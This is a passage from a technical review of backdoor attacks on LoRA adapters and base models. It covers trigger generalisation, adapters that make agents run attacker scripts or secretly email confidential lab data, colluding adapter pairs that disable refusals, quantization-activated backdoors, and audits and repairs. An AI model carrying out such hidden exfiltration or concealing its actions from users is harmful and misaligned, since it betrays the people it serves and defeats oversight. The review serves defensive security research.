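| Masking personal data | Leaves the data visible | 95.7% | 96.3% | 77% | 18% |
| Medical advice | Recommends one brand of drug | 0.65 | 0.64 | 67% | 34% |
| Writing satirical Russian news | Adds a fixed sentence | 2.33 | 2.17 | 94% | 14% |
| Turning questions into database queries | Writes a command that deletes a table | 93.6% | 93.1% | 94% | 26% |

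The task scores barely change, so a company that accepted adapters on task scores alone would accept all six. The false trigger rates are the attack's main weakness. The test inputs included near misses, such as part of a trigger sentence or a different politician's name, so the chatbot's rate of a third doesn't measure how often it would insult someone in ordinary conversations. But the genuine chatbot, masker and medical adviser never showed the attacker's behaviour on these inputs, so anyone who ran the same inputs through both versions would quickly see the difference.

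The paper reports that its method cuts false triggers by 50 to 70 per cent, but that is relative to the least precise rival method. Chen and colleagues also tried a plain weighted average of the genuine and poisoned adapters, tuned to about the same attack success. Compared with that average, their careful blending cut false triggers from 9 to 7 per cent for the safety judge, from 42 to 35 for the chatbot, from 32 to 18 for the masker and from 40 to 34 for the medical adviser. All four improved, but only the masker's improvement was large. An attacker can also favour success over stealth, and a variant that did so reached 86 to 96 per cent attack success on the first four adapters, with false trigger rates of 23 to 75 per cent.

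This attack is the closest to adapter substitution of the published attacks discussed here, because it produces an adapter with the same structure as a known one and nearly the same task performance. A company whose approved adapter has been replaced can still compare the replacement with the approved file, but someone who downloads the altered version from a hub may have no original to compare it with.

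### What activates a trigger

Testers rarely know the trigger, so it matters how closely a test input must resemble it to reveal the backdoor. Lelle (2026) studied this in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, using an adapter that labels messages "injection" or "benign" to screen for prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model ignore its instructions. The attacker in this study controls the adapter's training but cannot change the base weights or the victim's software, and wants the adapter to label any message that begins with a certain citation "benign".

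The citation was to section 3.2 of RFC 8472, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. On the small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a rank-16 adapter reached 100 per cent attack success when about 4 per cent of its training examples were poisoned. Its accuracy on clean messages was 96 per cent, the same as an adapter trained with no poisoned examples. Lelle then put other text in front of the malicious messages and counted how many passed. These are the results for the most heavily poisoned adapter.

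| Text in front of the malicious message | Share that passed as benign |
|---|---|
| The exact citation from training | 100% |
| The same citation with different capitals, spacing or punctuation | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 90% |
| ISO, OWASP, CWE or NIST citations with a section number | 17% |
| Citations to the same four without a section number | 18% |
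| Laws and regulations | 5% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

Lelle used the same form for RFC citations and for citations of other technical standards and security guidance, from ISO, OWASP, CWE and NIST. The model learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number, rather than to technical citations in general, and the section number made little difference.

One example from each category is therefore a poor sample of that category. A tester who thinks the trigger might be a technical citation, and tries a few from ISO and NIST, has not tested for a trigger based on RFCs. But a test prompt that mentions any RFC will probably set off the backdoor, even if the attacker used a different RFC and a different sentence.

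Lelle overstates the result in concluding that a tester who probes only with broad categories misses the backdoor entirely. An ISO or NIST citation would let through 17 per cent of the test set's 60 malicious messages on average, or about ten, while the adapter with no poisoned examples let through none. A tester with a clean adapter to compare against would have good reason to investigate, and Lelle's own detectors use faint signals like this one.

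Weaker backdoors are harder for testers to find. One adapter trained on fewer poisoned examples let 53 per cent of malicious messages through after the exact citation but only 26 per cent after other RFC citations. An attacker who wants a reliable backdoor may therefore have to accept one that is easier to set off by accident. In this experiment, reducing the adapter's rank weakened the hidden behaviour before it affected the advertised one. The amount of poisoned data that gave 100 per cent success at rank 16 gave only 53 per cent at rank 8, while accuracy on clean messages hardly changed.

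It is also hard to predict which part of a trigger will activate the backdoor. When Lelle trained Llama 3.2 1B with the same trigger, the backdoor came to depend on the word "per", which introduced the citation. Messages passed 90 per cent of the time after any text that began with a lowercase "per", and 5 per cent of the time after other text. This makes "per" a poor trigger for an attacker, because people often begin sentences with phrases like "per our agreement". A different trigger, a sentence of mostly common words about an administrator's override, produced a backdoor with no single key word. It worked 79 per cent of the time on average, depended on capitalisation, and did not carry over to any other category that Lelle tried. The RFC result therefore shows one way that a trigger can generalise, and testers can't assume that the next backdoor will behave the same way.

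A backdoor can also fire on phrases that resemble its trigger. Dong and colleagues tested twenty rewordings of one adapter's trigger, "Please tell me more about that". "Please share more about that" activated the backdoor 95 per cent of the time, but "Can you give me a bit more insight?" did so only 6 per cent of the time, although it means almost the same thing. Rewordings that began with "Please" averaged 81 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Chen and colleagues found that the backdoor fired more often the closer a substitute was to the real trigger, including when the trigger was a topic and the substitute was a related name.

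Testers therefore need to vary the wording as well as the subject. For the finance assistant, they could take one invoice that deserves rejection and submit it many times, changing only the supplier's name, then the currency, then the phrasing of the cover note. They can try every supplier on the company's list, but they can't try everything else that might appear on an invoice, so a clean result means only that the tests didn't come close enough to a trigger. Running the same tests on the approved adapter helps, because even a few extra approvals from the adapter being tested then stand out.

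### Adapters that control tools

In the experiments so far, the attacker gets a wrong label or bad text. Dong and colleagues also tested what happens when software acts on the output. They used the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, because the smaller models could fail to use tools correctly even without an attack, and connected it to LangChain, a framework that passes a model's commands to other programs.

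In one case, the trigger was a request to install a popular code editor, and the adapter had to make the model download and run the attacker's script. The researchers used a harmless script in place of malware. They had GPT-3.5 reword the request in 100 ways, since a real user would not type the exact trigger. With the best FUSION adapter, 99 per cent of the outputs contained the download command and 86 per cent would have run. None of 100 unrelated requests triggered the attack. In the other two FUSION settings, only 23 and 28 per cent of the outputs would have run, while simple poisoning reached 64 per cent at its best.

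In the other case, the adapter had to make the model send a phishing email to a chosen person. Simple poisoning produced the attacker's text 45 and 63 per cent of the time at two settings, while FUSION did not work at all. The researchers suspect that the email tool's longer instructions weakened the link between the trigger and the response.

Kaplan (2026) presents a demonstration of data theft in *The Mole in the Model*, a post on originsec's research page, and argues that companies misjudge the risk when they run open-weight models on their own machines. They do this to keep their data off other people's servers, which treats the network as the threat, even though the agent built on the model has access to the tools.

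Red Hat, which sells software for running models, reproduced the demonstration in *LoRA backdoor threat* (September 2026). It used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters, as the base model. The adapter had 8.8 million parameters, took up 35 MB and trained in about six minutes on a gaming graphics card. Red Hat controlled everything from the training to the server that loaded the adapter, so the exercise doesn't show how an outsider would get a malicious adapter loaded.

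The model played an assistant in a pharmaceutical laboratory with access to an email tool. When a user pasted in confidential measurements of an unpublished compound and asked for help writing about them, the model emailed the compound's name and measurements to an outside address, then replied without mentioning the email. It wrote its reasons in a block of text that the chat program removes before display. The trigger was a kind of content rather than a fixed phrase, so searching messages for one suspicious string would not find it.

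Red Hat tested the model with the adapter on four prompts. Two contained confidential data, and the model leaked it both times. The other two were controls, a public question about pharmacology and a request to email a colleague, and the model handled both without leaking anything. The base model without the adapter leaked nothing on any of the four.

The demonstration used a very small model, a handful of prompts and a stub email tool that added each message to a local file and never connected to a network. A backdoor that worked only half the time would still succeed on both of two attempts a quarter of the time. One with a false trigger rate of 30 per cent, close to what Chen and colleagues measured for their chatbot, would leave both controls clean about half the time. The demonstration proves that a 35 MB file can contain this behaviour, but not how reliable or selective the behaviour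 is.

The model with the adapter also had flaws in its ordinary work. When asked for help with a section on stability, the base model offered a draft, but the model with the adapter replied with a three-line summary for the team. In the control email, it changed an assay "walkthrough" to a "walkaround" in the subject line. A daily user might well complain about the assistant's quality without suspecting theft.

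The leak was hidden from the user, but the outside address was in the tool call in plain text. An email tool that accepted only the company's own addresses would have refused to send the email.

### Whether the results carry over to large deployed systems

The largest model in these adapter experiments had 33 billion parameters, and most had seven billion or fewer. Companies can now deploy much larger models and add long instructions, document search, filters and permission checks.

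Some evidence suggests that larger models are easier to attack. Dong and colleagues found the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA harder to compromise than the larger versions, though they suspected that this was related to how Meta trained it. Lelle found that the same amount of poisoned data had no effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen but gave 58 per cent attack success on the 7-billion version.

The basic attack also works on many kinds of model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post published by the company AISLE, Mada reports using LoRA to backdoor five open-weight models with different architectures. The backdoored models inserted malicious code when working on particular codebases and otherwise behaved normally. Safety training doesn't seem to prevent such attacks. Dong and colleagues report that simple poisoning could still be highly successful on Llama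 2 and Llama 3, which Meta had tested and trained against misuse. They also cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), in which backdoors in versions of Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, survived safety training. That experiment trained full models rather than adapters, so it is better evidence about large models than about small adapter files.

The evidence against carry-over mostly concerns the success rates of particular methods. FUSION had a success rate of 80 to 100 per cent in its inventors' main test, but only 21 to 64 per cent when Chen and colleagues adapted it for their first four adapters. They may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors did, but the gap is still large for two sets of experiments on models of similar size. FUSION's failure with the email tool is a bigger problem for an attacker, because deployed assistants often have much longer instructions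 than that tool did.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran representative attacks under uniform conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with size. Attacks that edit weights directly were much less effective on modern models than on earlier ones. A backdoor that carries over from one language to another failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, although earlier work had reported it as nearly perfect on larger models. A test on a small model can therefore overstate or understate the danger to a large one.

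The narrowness of the tasks may matter less than it seems, because in Chen's experiments the attack succeeded about as often on the general chatbot as on the adapter that only masks personal data. The effect of the surrounding system is more uncertain. None of these studies reports testing an adapter with a hidden behaviour in a complete commercial deployment that combines long conversations, retrieved documents, output filters and restricted tools.

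Hidden adapters would probably work on large models, because the basic attack has succeeded across several model families and a wide range of sizes. The percentages are much less likely to transfer. A determined attacker can also do better than the averages by training several adapters, testing them on a copy of an open-weight base and using the best one. The company would have to measure its risk on its own base model, with its own instructions and tools, because it can't work that out from Chen's 82 per cent or Red Hat's two leaks out of two.

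## Behaviour that appears only when components are combined

A system may be unsafe even if the company has reviewed and approved its base model and each adapter separately, because components of a neural network usually change how other components behave.

The assumption does little harm for the four assistants as described so far. Each request uses only one adapter, so if the company tested the finance adapter on the base it serves, it tested the whole computation. But if the company applies two adapters to the same request, such as finance and a house writing style, or compresses the base after the review to fit it on cheaper hardware, the result is a model that nobody has tested, even though every part of it has passed.

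### Why the effects of two adapters don't simply add up

When a server applies two adapters to the same matrix, the weights become W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ (ignoring the scales). The output at that matrix is the base's output plus each adapter's contribution. Any behaviour that appears only when both adapters are present comes from the nonlinear steps that follow.

Take SiLU, the switch-like function in Llama's feed-forward part. Suppose the base sends it −6 for some input, and each adapter adds 5.

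| Adapters loaded | Number entering SiLU | Number leaving SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | −0.01 |
| First only | −1 | −0.27 |
| Second only | −1 | −0.27 |
| Both | 4 | 3.93 |

A reviewer who measured the two adapters separately and added up the changes would predict about −0.52, but the actual result is 3.93. This channel is almost closed when either adapter is tested alone, but opens when the two are combined.

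Depth has a similar effect even without a nonlinear function. If the first adapter modifies one layer and the second modifies the next, the two layers together multiply the input by

(W₂ + B₂A₂)(W₁ + B₁A₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂B₁A₁ + B₂A₂W₁ + B₂A₂B₁A₁

The last term exists only when both adapters are present. The first adapter could add a pattern that the base model neither produces nor responds to, and the second could respond only to that pattern. Each adapter would then appear to do nothing by itself.

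The merging software can introduce further terms. If it adds the thin matrices before multiplying them, the result is (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which contains B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, terms that belong to neither adapter. *LoRATK* used a setting in Hugging Face's adapter library that merges accurately, and notes that people commonly use a different one.

Most combinations are probably harmless, and operators merge adapters because the useful effects often survive. But under the formula, the combined effect can be anything from nearly the sum of the separate effects to something completely unexpected, so the company can't predict it by reviewing the two components separately.

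### One backdoor merged into many adapters

In *LoRATK*, which extends FUSION, the attacker trains one backdoor adapter for a popular base model, merges it with other people's published task adapters without further training, and uploads the results. The backdoor adapter is harmful by itself, so *LoRATK* tests whether hidden behaviour survives merging, not whether merging creates it.

The experiments covered common-sense reasoning, medical examination questions and programming. The hidden behaviours were complying with harmful requests, giving hostile answers and refusing to answer. These are the average results for the merging method the paper recommends.

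| Base model | Task | Score before merging | Score after merging | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Common sense | 87.5% | 84.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medicine | 65.0% | 62.5% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Programming | 43.7% | 34.0% | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Common sense | 86.2% | 85.7% | 72.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Medicine | 60.0% | 57.5% | 99.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Programming | 34.3% | 26.3% | 99.4% |

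The backdoor usually survived, and on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, it worked about 97 per cent of the time for both medicine and programming. The programming adapters lost more than a fifth of their score on both Llama and Mistral, so the paper's claim that its attack consistently preserves task accuracy is too strong. Each experiment also ran only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

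The simplest kind of merge gave much less predictable results. On Llama, the backdoor adapters worked almost perfectly alone, but after merging with common-sense adapters they succeeded between 34 and 96.5 per cent of the time, depending on which matrices the adapters modified. On Mistral, the backdoor still succeeded nearly 99 per cent of the time with the medical adapters, but the medical score fell from 60 to 22 per cent. A company therefore can't rely on merging an untrusted adapter with a trusted one to weaken a backdoor.

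The main worry for the company with four assistants is that someone who had copied its adapters and trained one backdoor for its base model could produce altered versions of all four with almost no extra work.

### Two adapters that are safe apart and unsafe together

In LoRATK's attack, a reviewer could in principle catch the backdoor adapter before anyone merged it. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) built pairs of adapters that would each pass such a review. One adapter wrote in a Shakespearean style and the other solved mathematics problems. When a user merged them, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

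The attacker in this study publishes both adapters on a hub, perhaps recommending that people use them together, but cannot change the base model, the hub's checks or the user's software. Combining the adapters activates the behaviour without a trigger phrase. The table gives the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, that the test's own classifier judged to have produced a harmful answer.

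| Model | No adapter | Style only | Mathematics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |

The exact rate depends on the classifier. A second classifier, Llama Guard 3, flagged 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs' answers, but it also flagged 25 to 32 per cent of answers from the models without adapters. Both classifiers flagged far more answers from the pairs than from the individual adapters.

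Ordinary use would give little warning. Scores on MMLU stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the base models', and the adapters were good at their advertised jobs. Ding also checked the two Llama adapters with PEFTGuard, a classifier that screens adapter weights for backdoors, and it labelled both benign. (Its training data contained nothing like them.)

Ding gradually increased each adapter's strength to see what happened between the safe and unsafe states. Each adapter alone made harmful answers somewhat more likely but barely changed the model's tendency to refuse. With both at full strength, refusals collapsed. This resembles the SiLU example, in which two changes that have almost no visible effect separately cross a threshold together.

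Pairing such an adapter with a trusted one may not expose it. Ding tested this on Llama with an ordinary coding adapter, which alone gave a harmful-answer rate of 16.0 per cent. Adding the style adapter gave 16.4 per cent, and adding the mathematics adapter instead gave 4.3 per cent, so the test would have missed both. However, one coding adapter on one model is weak evidence that the malicious adapters are safe with every partner except the intended one. The coding adapter alone had nearly tripled the base model's rate, with no attacker involved, so a company has reason to test combinations even if it trusts every supplier.

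Groups of three and four adapters also worked, reaching about 65 per cent together, while their members averaged below 1 per cent alone. Ding does not report how the pairs within those groups behaved, so it is unclear whether testing every pair would have exposed the groups.

This attack is hard to use against the company's four assistants because each request uses only one adapter. An attacker would have to get two matched adapters approved or substituted, and the server would have to apply both at once. Firms that assemble a model from several public adapters are much more exposed.

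### When the other component is a compressed base

An attacker who makes only one adapter can still exploit a combination if the operator predictably supplies the other half, for example by quantizing the model. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory and time. At 4 bits, the 16 GB base from our earlier example shrinks to roughly 4 GB.

In the simplest quantization method, the software divides each weight by a scale shared by a group of weights, rounds the result to one of 16 whole numbers, and multiplies by the scale again. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.047 becomes 2.35, then 2, and finally 0.04, an error of −0.007. If E is the matrix of these errors, the quantized base with an adapter has weights W + E + BA, which is the two-adapter formula with E in place of the second adapter.

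In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an adapter could pass a review on the full-precision base and misbehave after quantization. Their attacker controls only the adapter, which runs on a genuine base, and doesn't know which quantization settings the victim will use. They altered three published adapters, each to change one kind of decision.

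| Adapter's task | Hidden change | Full precision | Five 4-bit methods the attacker had prepared for | Other settings of three of those methods | Other 4-bit software | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening content | Passes one category of unsafe request as safe | 7% | 48–94% | 25–94% | 44% | 12% |
| Judging the tone of financial text | Labels negative text neutral | 1% | 94–100% | 39–100% | 40–78% | 16% |
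| Choosing a software function | Calls a different function | 0% | 88–98% | 33–96% | 44–55% | 12% |

The percentages are attack success rates. The content screener's 7 per cent at full precision does not indicate tampering, since the genuine adapter made the same mistake equally often. After 4-bit quantization by the five main methods, the genuine adapters produced the attacker's answer at most 10 per cent of the time. Simple statistics of the weights, such as their overall size, barely differed between the genuine and altered versions.

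The attack weakened when the settings differed from those the attacker had prepared for, and at 8 bits it mostly failed. Even so, a 40 per cent chance of passing a forbidden request is serious for a program meant only to block such requests. The altered adapters usually performed their ordinary tasks well. The one clear exception was the function adapter, which under one 4-bit method called the attacker's function on 14 per cent of unrelated requests, something its users would probably notice.

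When the adapter was merged into the base before quantizing, average success fell to between 43 and 63 per cent for the three tasks, but individual results for the content screener and the function adapter ranged from 2 to 98 per cent. The two arrangements normally differ only by rounding, but here the rounding activates the hidden behaviour, so approval of one arrangement doesn't carry over to the other.

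Quantization can also harm performance without an attacker. Two of the five methods cut the genuine finance adapter's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, from 96 to 79 per cent. A company that tested only the full-precision version would greatly overestimate how well its quantized product performs.

### Testing and repairing the quantized version

The obvious defence is to test the model that the company will serve. Li and colleagues propose a paired audit, which runs the same labelled inputs through the adapter on the full-precision base and on the quantized base. For each category of input, the auditor counts the answers that changed from right to wrong after quantization. The auditor rejects the adapter if any count exceeds a set limit.

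The audit used 100 batches of inputs for each of the 15 combinations of task and quantization method. It rejected the altered adapter on all 100 batches in 14 combinations and on 99 in the other. Its only false alarms were four rejections of the genuine finance adapter and one of the genuine function adapter, all under the same quantization method.

These results are encouraging but somewhat overstate how well the audit works. The altered adapters changed most or all of the answers in a category, which makes them easy to catch. The limits were also generous, at 12.5 per cent for content screening and 50 per cent for the other two tasks. An attack that changed four in ten answers about negative news would pass. An attack whose target made up only one in sixty of the unsafe inputs would also pass, because even complete success would change less than 2 per cent of the answers in that category.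 The audit deals well with the change in precision, but narrow triggers are still hard to find, as they are in single adapters.

Li and colleagues also tried to repair the altered adapters. The table gives the average attack success over the five methods.

| Repair | Content screening | Financial tone | Function choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 99% | 94% |
| Removing the smallest 30% of the adapter's weights | 68% | 99% | 93% |
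| Halving the adapter's strength | 10% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Retraining on the quantized base | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |

Halving the adapter's strength also lowered the finance adapter's F1 by 22 points. Retraining used at most 256 trusted examples per task and either barely changed accuracy or improved it, so it is the best of the three. However, the company would have to repeat it for each quantization setting. Repair is mainly useful to someone who has no clean copy of the adapter to restore.

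### Whether malice belongs to the file

The altered adapter in the quantization study can be called malicious even if it is harmless on every base but one. The genuine adapter behaved well on the same quantized base, so the difference must lie in the altered file, and an attacker put it there deliberately.

Every adapter is harmful on some base. Suppose an honest adapter adds the update BA, and a harmful model of the right shape has weights M. Applying the adapter to a base with weights M − BA produces exactly M. A file therefore can't be classed as malicious just because it is harmful in at least one configuration. In Ding's pairs, removing either adapter ends the harm, and each behaved acceptably when paired with a different adapter, so tests alone can't show which of the two is to blame.

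Separating harm from malice is more useful. An adapter file has no behaviour until a server combines it with a base model, so only a configuration can be harmful. Malice is a matter of what the file's maker intended, and the evidence for it is in how they trained and distributed the file. The coding adapter that weakened Llama's refusals was harmful to some degree, though nobody intended it. An investigator after an incident needs to know about malice, but an operator deciding what to run mostly needs to know about harm.

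A public hub has a harder decision because it must accept or reject files without knowing how people will use them. It should probably reject a file if it does harm in configurations that people commonly run. An adapter that is dangerous with only one base still threatens many users if that base is a 4-bit version of a popular model, but almost no one if nobody runs that base.

### What an approval covers and what it costs

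A review therefore certifies a specific combination of components at a specific precision. For the finance assistant, the approval should identify the base model, every adapter and its strength, the quantization method and its settings, and whether the company merges the adapters before or after quantizing. A manifest can record most of this. Li and colleagues similarly argue that an audit should apply to the combination a company serves, and that the company should renew the audit whenever that combination changes.

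The obvious objection to reviewing every pair of adapters is the machine time required. With 20 adapters, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If one automated review takes half an hour on one machine, a hypothetical but reasonable figure, reviewing all the pairs would take 95 hours on that machine.

| What the company tests, at one precision | Reviews | Machine time |
|---|---|---|
| Each adapter alone | 20 | 10 hours |
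| Every pair | 190 | 95 hours |
| Every set of three | 1,140 | 570 hours |
| Every possible set | 1,048,575 | About 60 years |

Even where every pair of adapters can be tested, there are too many larger sets to test them all. Ding considers a hub with 10,000 adapters, which would have about 50 million pairs, and concludes that exhaustive checking is impossible. That is true for a hub, which can't control what its users load together. The problem is much smaller for a company, which can configure its server to refuse unapproved combinations. If each of 20 assistants uses one adapter at one precision, the company needs only 20 reviews.

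Updates then account for much of the work. Replacing one adapter takes a single review if the company always serves it alone, or 20 if employees can pair it with any of the other 19. A new version of the base, or a change in how the company quantizes it, invalidates every approval. If all pairs are allowed, the company must then repeat 210 reviews, which take about 105 hours of machine time, before it can put the new base into service.

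## Altered base weights beneath an unchanged adapter

A company that updates its own base model knows it has to test its adapters again, but nobody there knows to do this when an attacker replaces the base weights. The four adapter files are still byte-for-byte identical to the approved ones, but the server now adds their contributions to the output of different weights.

An adapter is a correction fitted to one base model. Suppose the company's original base gives a valid invoice a score of −1 for "approve", and the finance adapter adds 2. The total is 1, so the assistant approves the invoice. If a slightly different base gives −1.2, the total is 0.8 and the assistant still approves it. If an unrelated base gives −6, the total is −4 and the assistant wrongly rejects it.

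In the earlier notation, an attacker who changes the base weights from W to W + D changes the output to

y = Wx + Dx + (α/r)BAx

The adapter's term does not compensate for D, because the adapter was trained before D existed. In a real model, the mismatch extends beyond D, because the altered early layers also change the vectors x that every later layer receives.

### How similar the new base has to be

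In *PortLLM*, Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated a vendor's update by further training Mistral 7B on OpenOrca, a large collection of instructions and answers. They then tested adapters made for the original model on the updated one, and compared them with adapters trained on the updated model.

| Task | Updated base, no adapter | Updated base, old adapter | Updated base, new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
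| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 87.5% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Tone of film reviews (SST-2) | 82.9% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 75.1% | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| What a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 75.1% | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 15.2% | 41.3% | 35.0% |

The old adapters came within about a point of the new ones on four tasks and beat the new one at mathematics. Khan and colleagues explain this by noting that the old and new adapters differ very little compared with the size of the model's weights. The accuracies are much better evidence than that argument, because an adapter is itself tiny next to the base weights and still raised accuracy on the implication task by 14 points.

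Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in *ReLoRA*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical papers, then shop reviews, then computer science papers, then news, and tested the same unchanged adapter after each stage. It always did worse than on its original base, but better than no adapter. Its best result on an updated base came after the fourth stage, when the base had been trained the longest, so the kind of update seems to matter more than the amount. Xu and colleagues suggest that news resembles the model's original training text.

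Both teams simulated most of their updates by training a larger LoRA adapter into the base, which is probably gentler than what a vendor does. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) also tested a real refresh, from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The two versions have the same layers and vocabulary, so old adapters load without errors. The adapters had learned how 19 people tag films, choosing among 15 tags. On the refreshed base, they were 7.2 percentage points less accurate on average and worse for 18 of the 19 people. They also got 23 per cent of the previously correct answers wrong. The average drop understates how many answers changed, because some newly correct answers offset the newly wrong ones.

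The adapter may not load at all if the base is replaced with a model from another generation. Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers where Qwen3-4B has 36, and three-quarters of Qwen3.5-4B's attention layers use a different design with different matrices. *Cross-LoRA* (2025), which presents one of several methods for addressing this problem, states that an adapter trained on one model cannot be applied directly to another without retraining. With Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini, only some of the old adapter's matrices have a counterpart of the same shape. Chen and colleagues tried to transfer Phi adapters with a published method, but it performed poorly.

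An adapter can load on a base model it doesn't work with, because loading mostly depends on the matrices having the right shape. If an attacker swapped in an unrelated model with matching shapes, the adapter would load, but its corrections would be meaningless for the new weights. All four assistants would get worse at once, and employees would complain. An attacker who wants to keep the substitution hidden therefore almost has to use a modified copy of the approved base. The refresh results suggest that even legitimate changes to the base can noticeably disturb adapters, but an attacker's change can be much narrower than a vendor's.

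### Whether a clean adapter removes a backdoor

Suppose the altered base gives "approve" a score of 8 whenever an invoice mentions the attacker's supplier. The clean finance adapter subtracts 2 from the score of a bad invoice, leaving 6, which is still high enough for the assistant to approve the invoice. The adapter's correction is too small because it was trained on a base that never produced an 8.

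Researchers have mostly studied a slightly different case, in which the base already contains the backdoor before a developer fine-tunes it. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* (Kurita et al., 2020) describes an attacker who publishes a pretrained model with a backdoor that may survive when a user fine-tunes the model on clean data. Full fine-tuning offers some protection, because changing every weight can overwrite the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer.

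LoRA doesn't change the base weights. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, measured how much this affects whether backdoors survive. They put backdoors into several models, trained each on clean film reviews and counted how often the trigger still produced the attacker's label. These are the attack success rates for LLaMA.

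| Trigger | Attacker used other reviews: full fine-tuning | Attacker used other reviews: LoRA | Attacker had the developer's data: full fine-tuning | Attacker had the developer's data: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 34% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| A fixed sentence | 14% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| A sentence structure | 47% | 71% | 92% | 99% |

A clean LoRA adapter removed almost none of the backdoor except when the trigger was a sentence structure. Zhao and colleagues think that structure may also have occurred in the clean reviews. Full fine-tuning did better, but it left the fixed-sentence backdoor nearly intact when the attacker had poisoned the same dataset that the developer later used. An insider at the company might well have access to that dataset.

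The obvious explanation for LoRA's failure is its low rank. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that the main problems are the strength and direction of the update. They analyse a single linear classifier with a backdoor and ask how far someone would have to scale up a clean adapter before the correct label won on triggered inputs. The scale must exceed

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

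Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the base weights and of the adapter's update. The number ρ_bd measures how strongly the trigger pushes towards the attacker's label, and ρ_eff measures how much the adapter supports the correct label after subtracting its own response to the trigger. If the two ρ values are equal and σ_pre is 20 times σ_Δ, the adapter has to be scaled up by a factor of more than 20. If ρ_eff is zero or negative, the formula gives no scale guaranteed to work.

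Experiments on real networks follow the same pattern, although these networks are not single linear classifiers. As Luong and Chen scaled up a trained adapter on LLaMA, the backdoor kept working almost perfectly and then weakened sharply. At a scale of 128, ordinary accuracy fell too. They also changed the training so that the adapter learned more of the clean task itself and avoided the base's dominant directions, then rescaled each layer. This cut the success of LLaMA's rare-word backdoor on film reviews from 100 to 2 per cent and lowered accuracy by about two points. It was much less effective on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the fixed-sentence backdoor still succeeded 75 per cent of the time in RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model. Full fine-tuning was even less effective on CoLA, where the backdoor still succeeded at least 98 per cent of the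 time in every model they tried.

Their method could help a company that downloads a base it doesn't fully trust and then trains its own adapters. It doesn't help if the company finished training an adapter before the base was swapped. That adapter wasn't trained on the altered base, so its training couldn't have weakened the backdoor. The figures for LoRA are therefore more likely to understate than overstate how well a backdoor survives base substitution, provided the new base is similar enough to the original for the adapter to work. This is an inference, because all of these experiments trained after poisoning the base, and none swapped the base beneath a finished adapter.

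### What longer training removes

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that fix software by reading files and running commands. The attacker supplies the base model, knows what kind of work it will do and can place a trigger in a file the agent may read, but cannot see the developer's training data. When the trigger appears, the agent sends a file of credentials to the attacker. The developer trains the model on clean examples of successful work and then uses reinforcement learning.

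| Model | Before the developer's training | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Training on examples removed most of the backdoor, whereas the LoRA training on film reviews did not. Reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. Backdoors also survived reinforcement learning in *Sleeper Agents*. A likely reason is that the trigger never appears during the clean tasks, so the rewards don't directly change how the model responds to it.

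The last column shows the results when the attacker worked further on the backdoor before supplying the model. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference. Several rounds of clean fine-tuning cut the effectiveness of ordinary backdoors by 50 to 70 per cent, while backdoors designed to be strengthened by clean training kept over 99 per cent. Cui and colleagues tested full fine-tuning and two methods that limit forgetting, but not LoRA. Still, a company can't count on routine training to clean a base that someone has prepared carefully.

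For base substitution, the results from before the developer's training may be the most relevant, because an attacker who swaps the base after that training avoids the stage that weakened the backdoor most. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7 per cent of 300 real software problems (about 100), but the version with the backdoor solved only 6.7 per cent (about 20). Any company that saw such a drop in its coding assistant would investigate, which could expose the attack. Zhan and colleagues correctly find that the strengthened backdoor reduces performance little more than the ordinary one, but that comparison leaves out the larger loss relative to the clean model.

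### Retrained weights, edited matrices and memory faults

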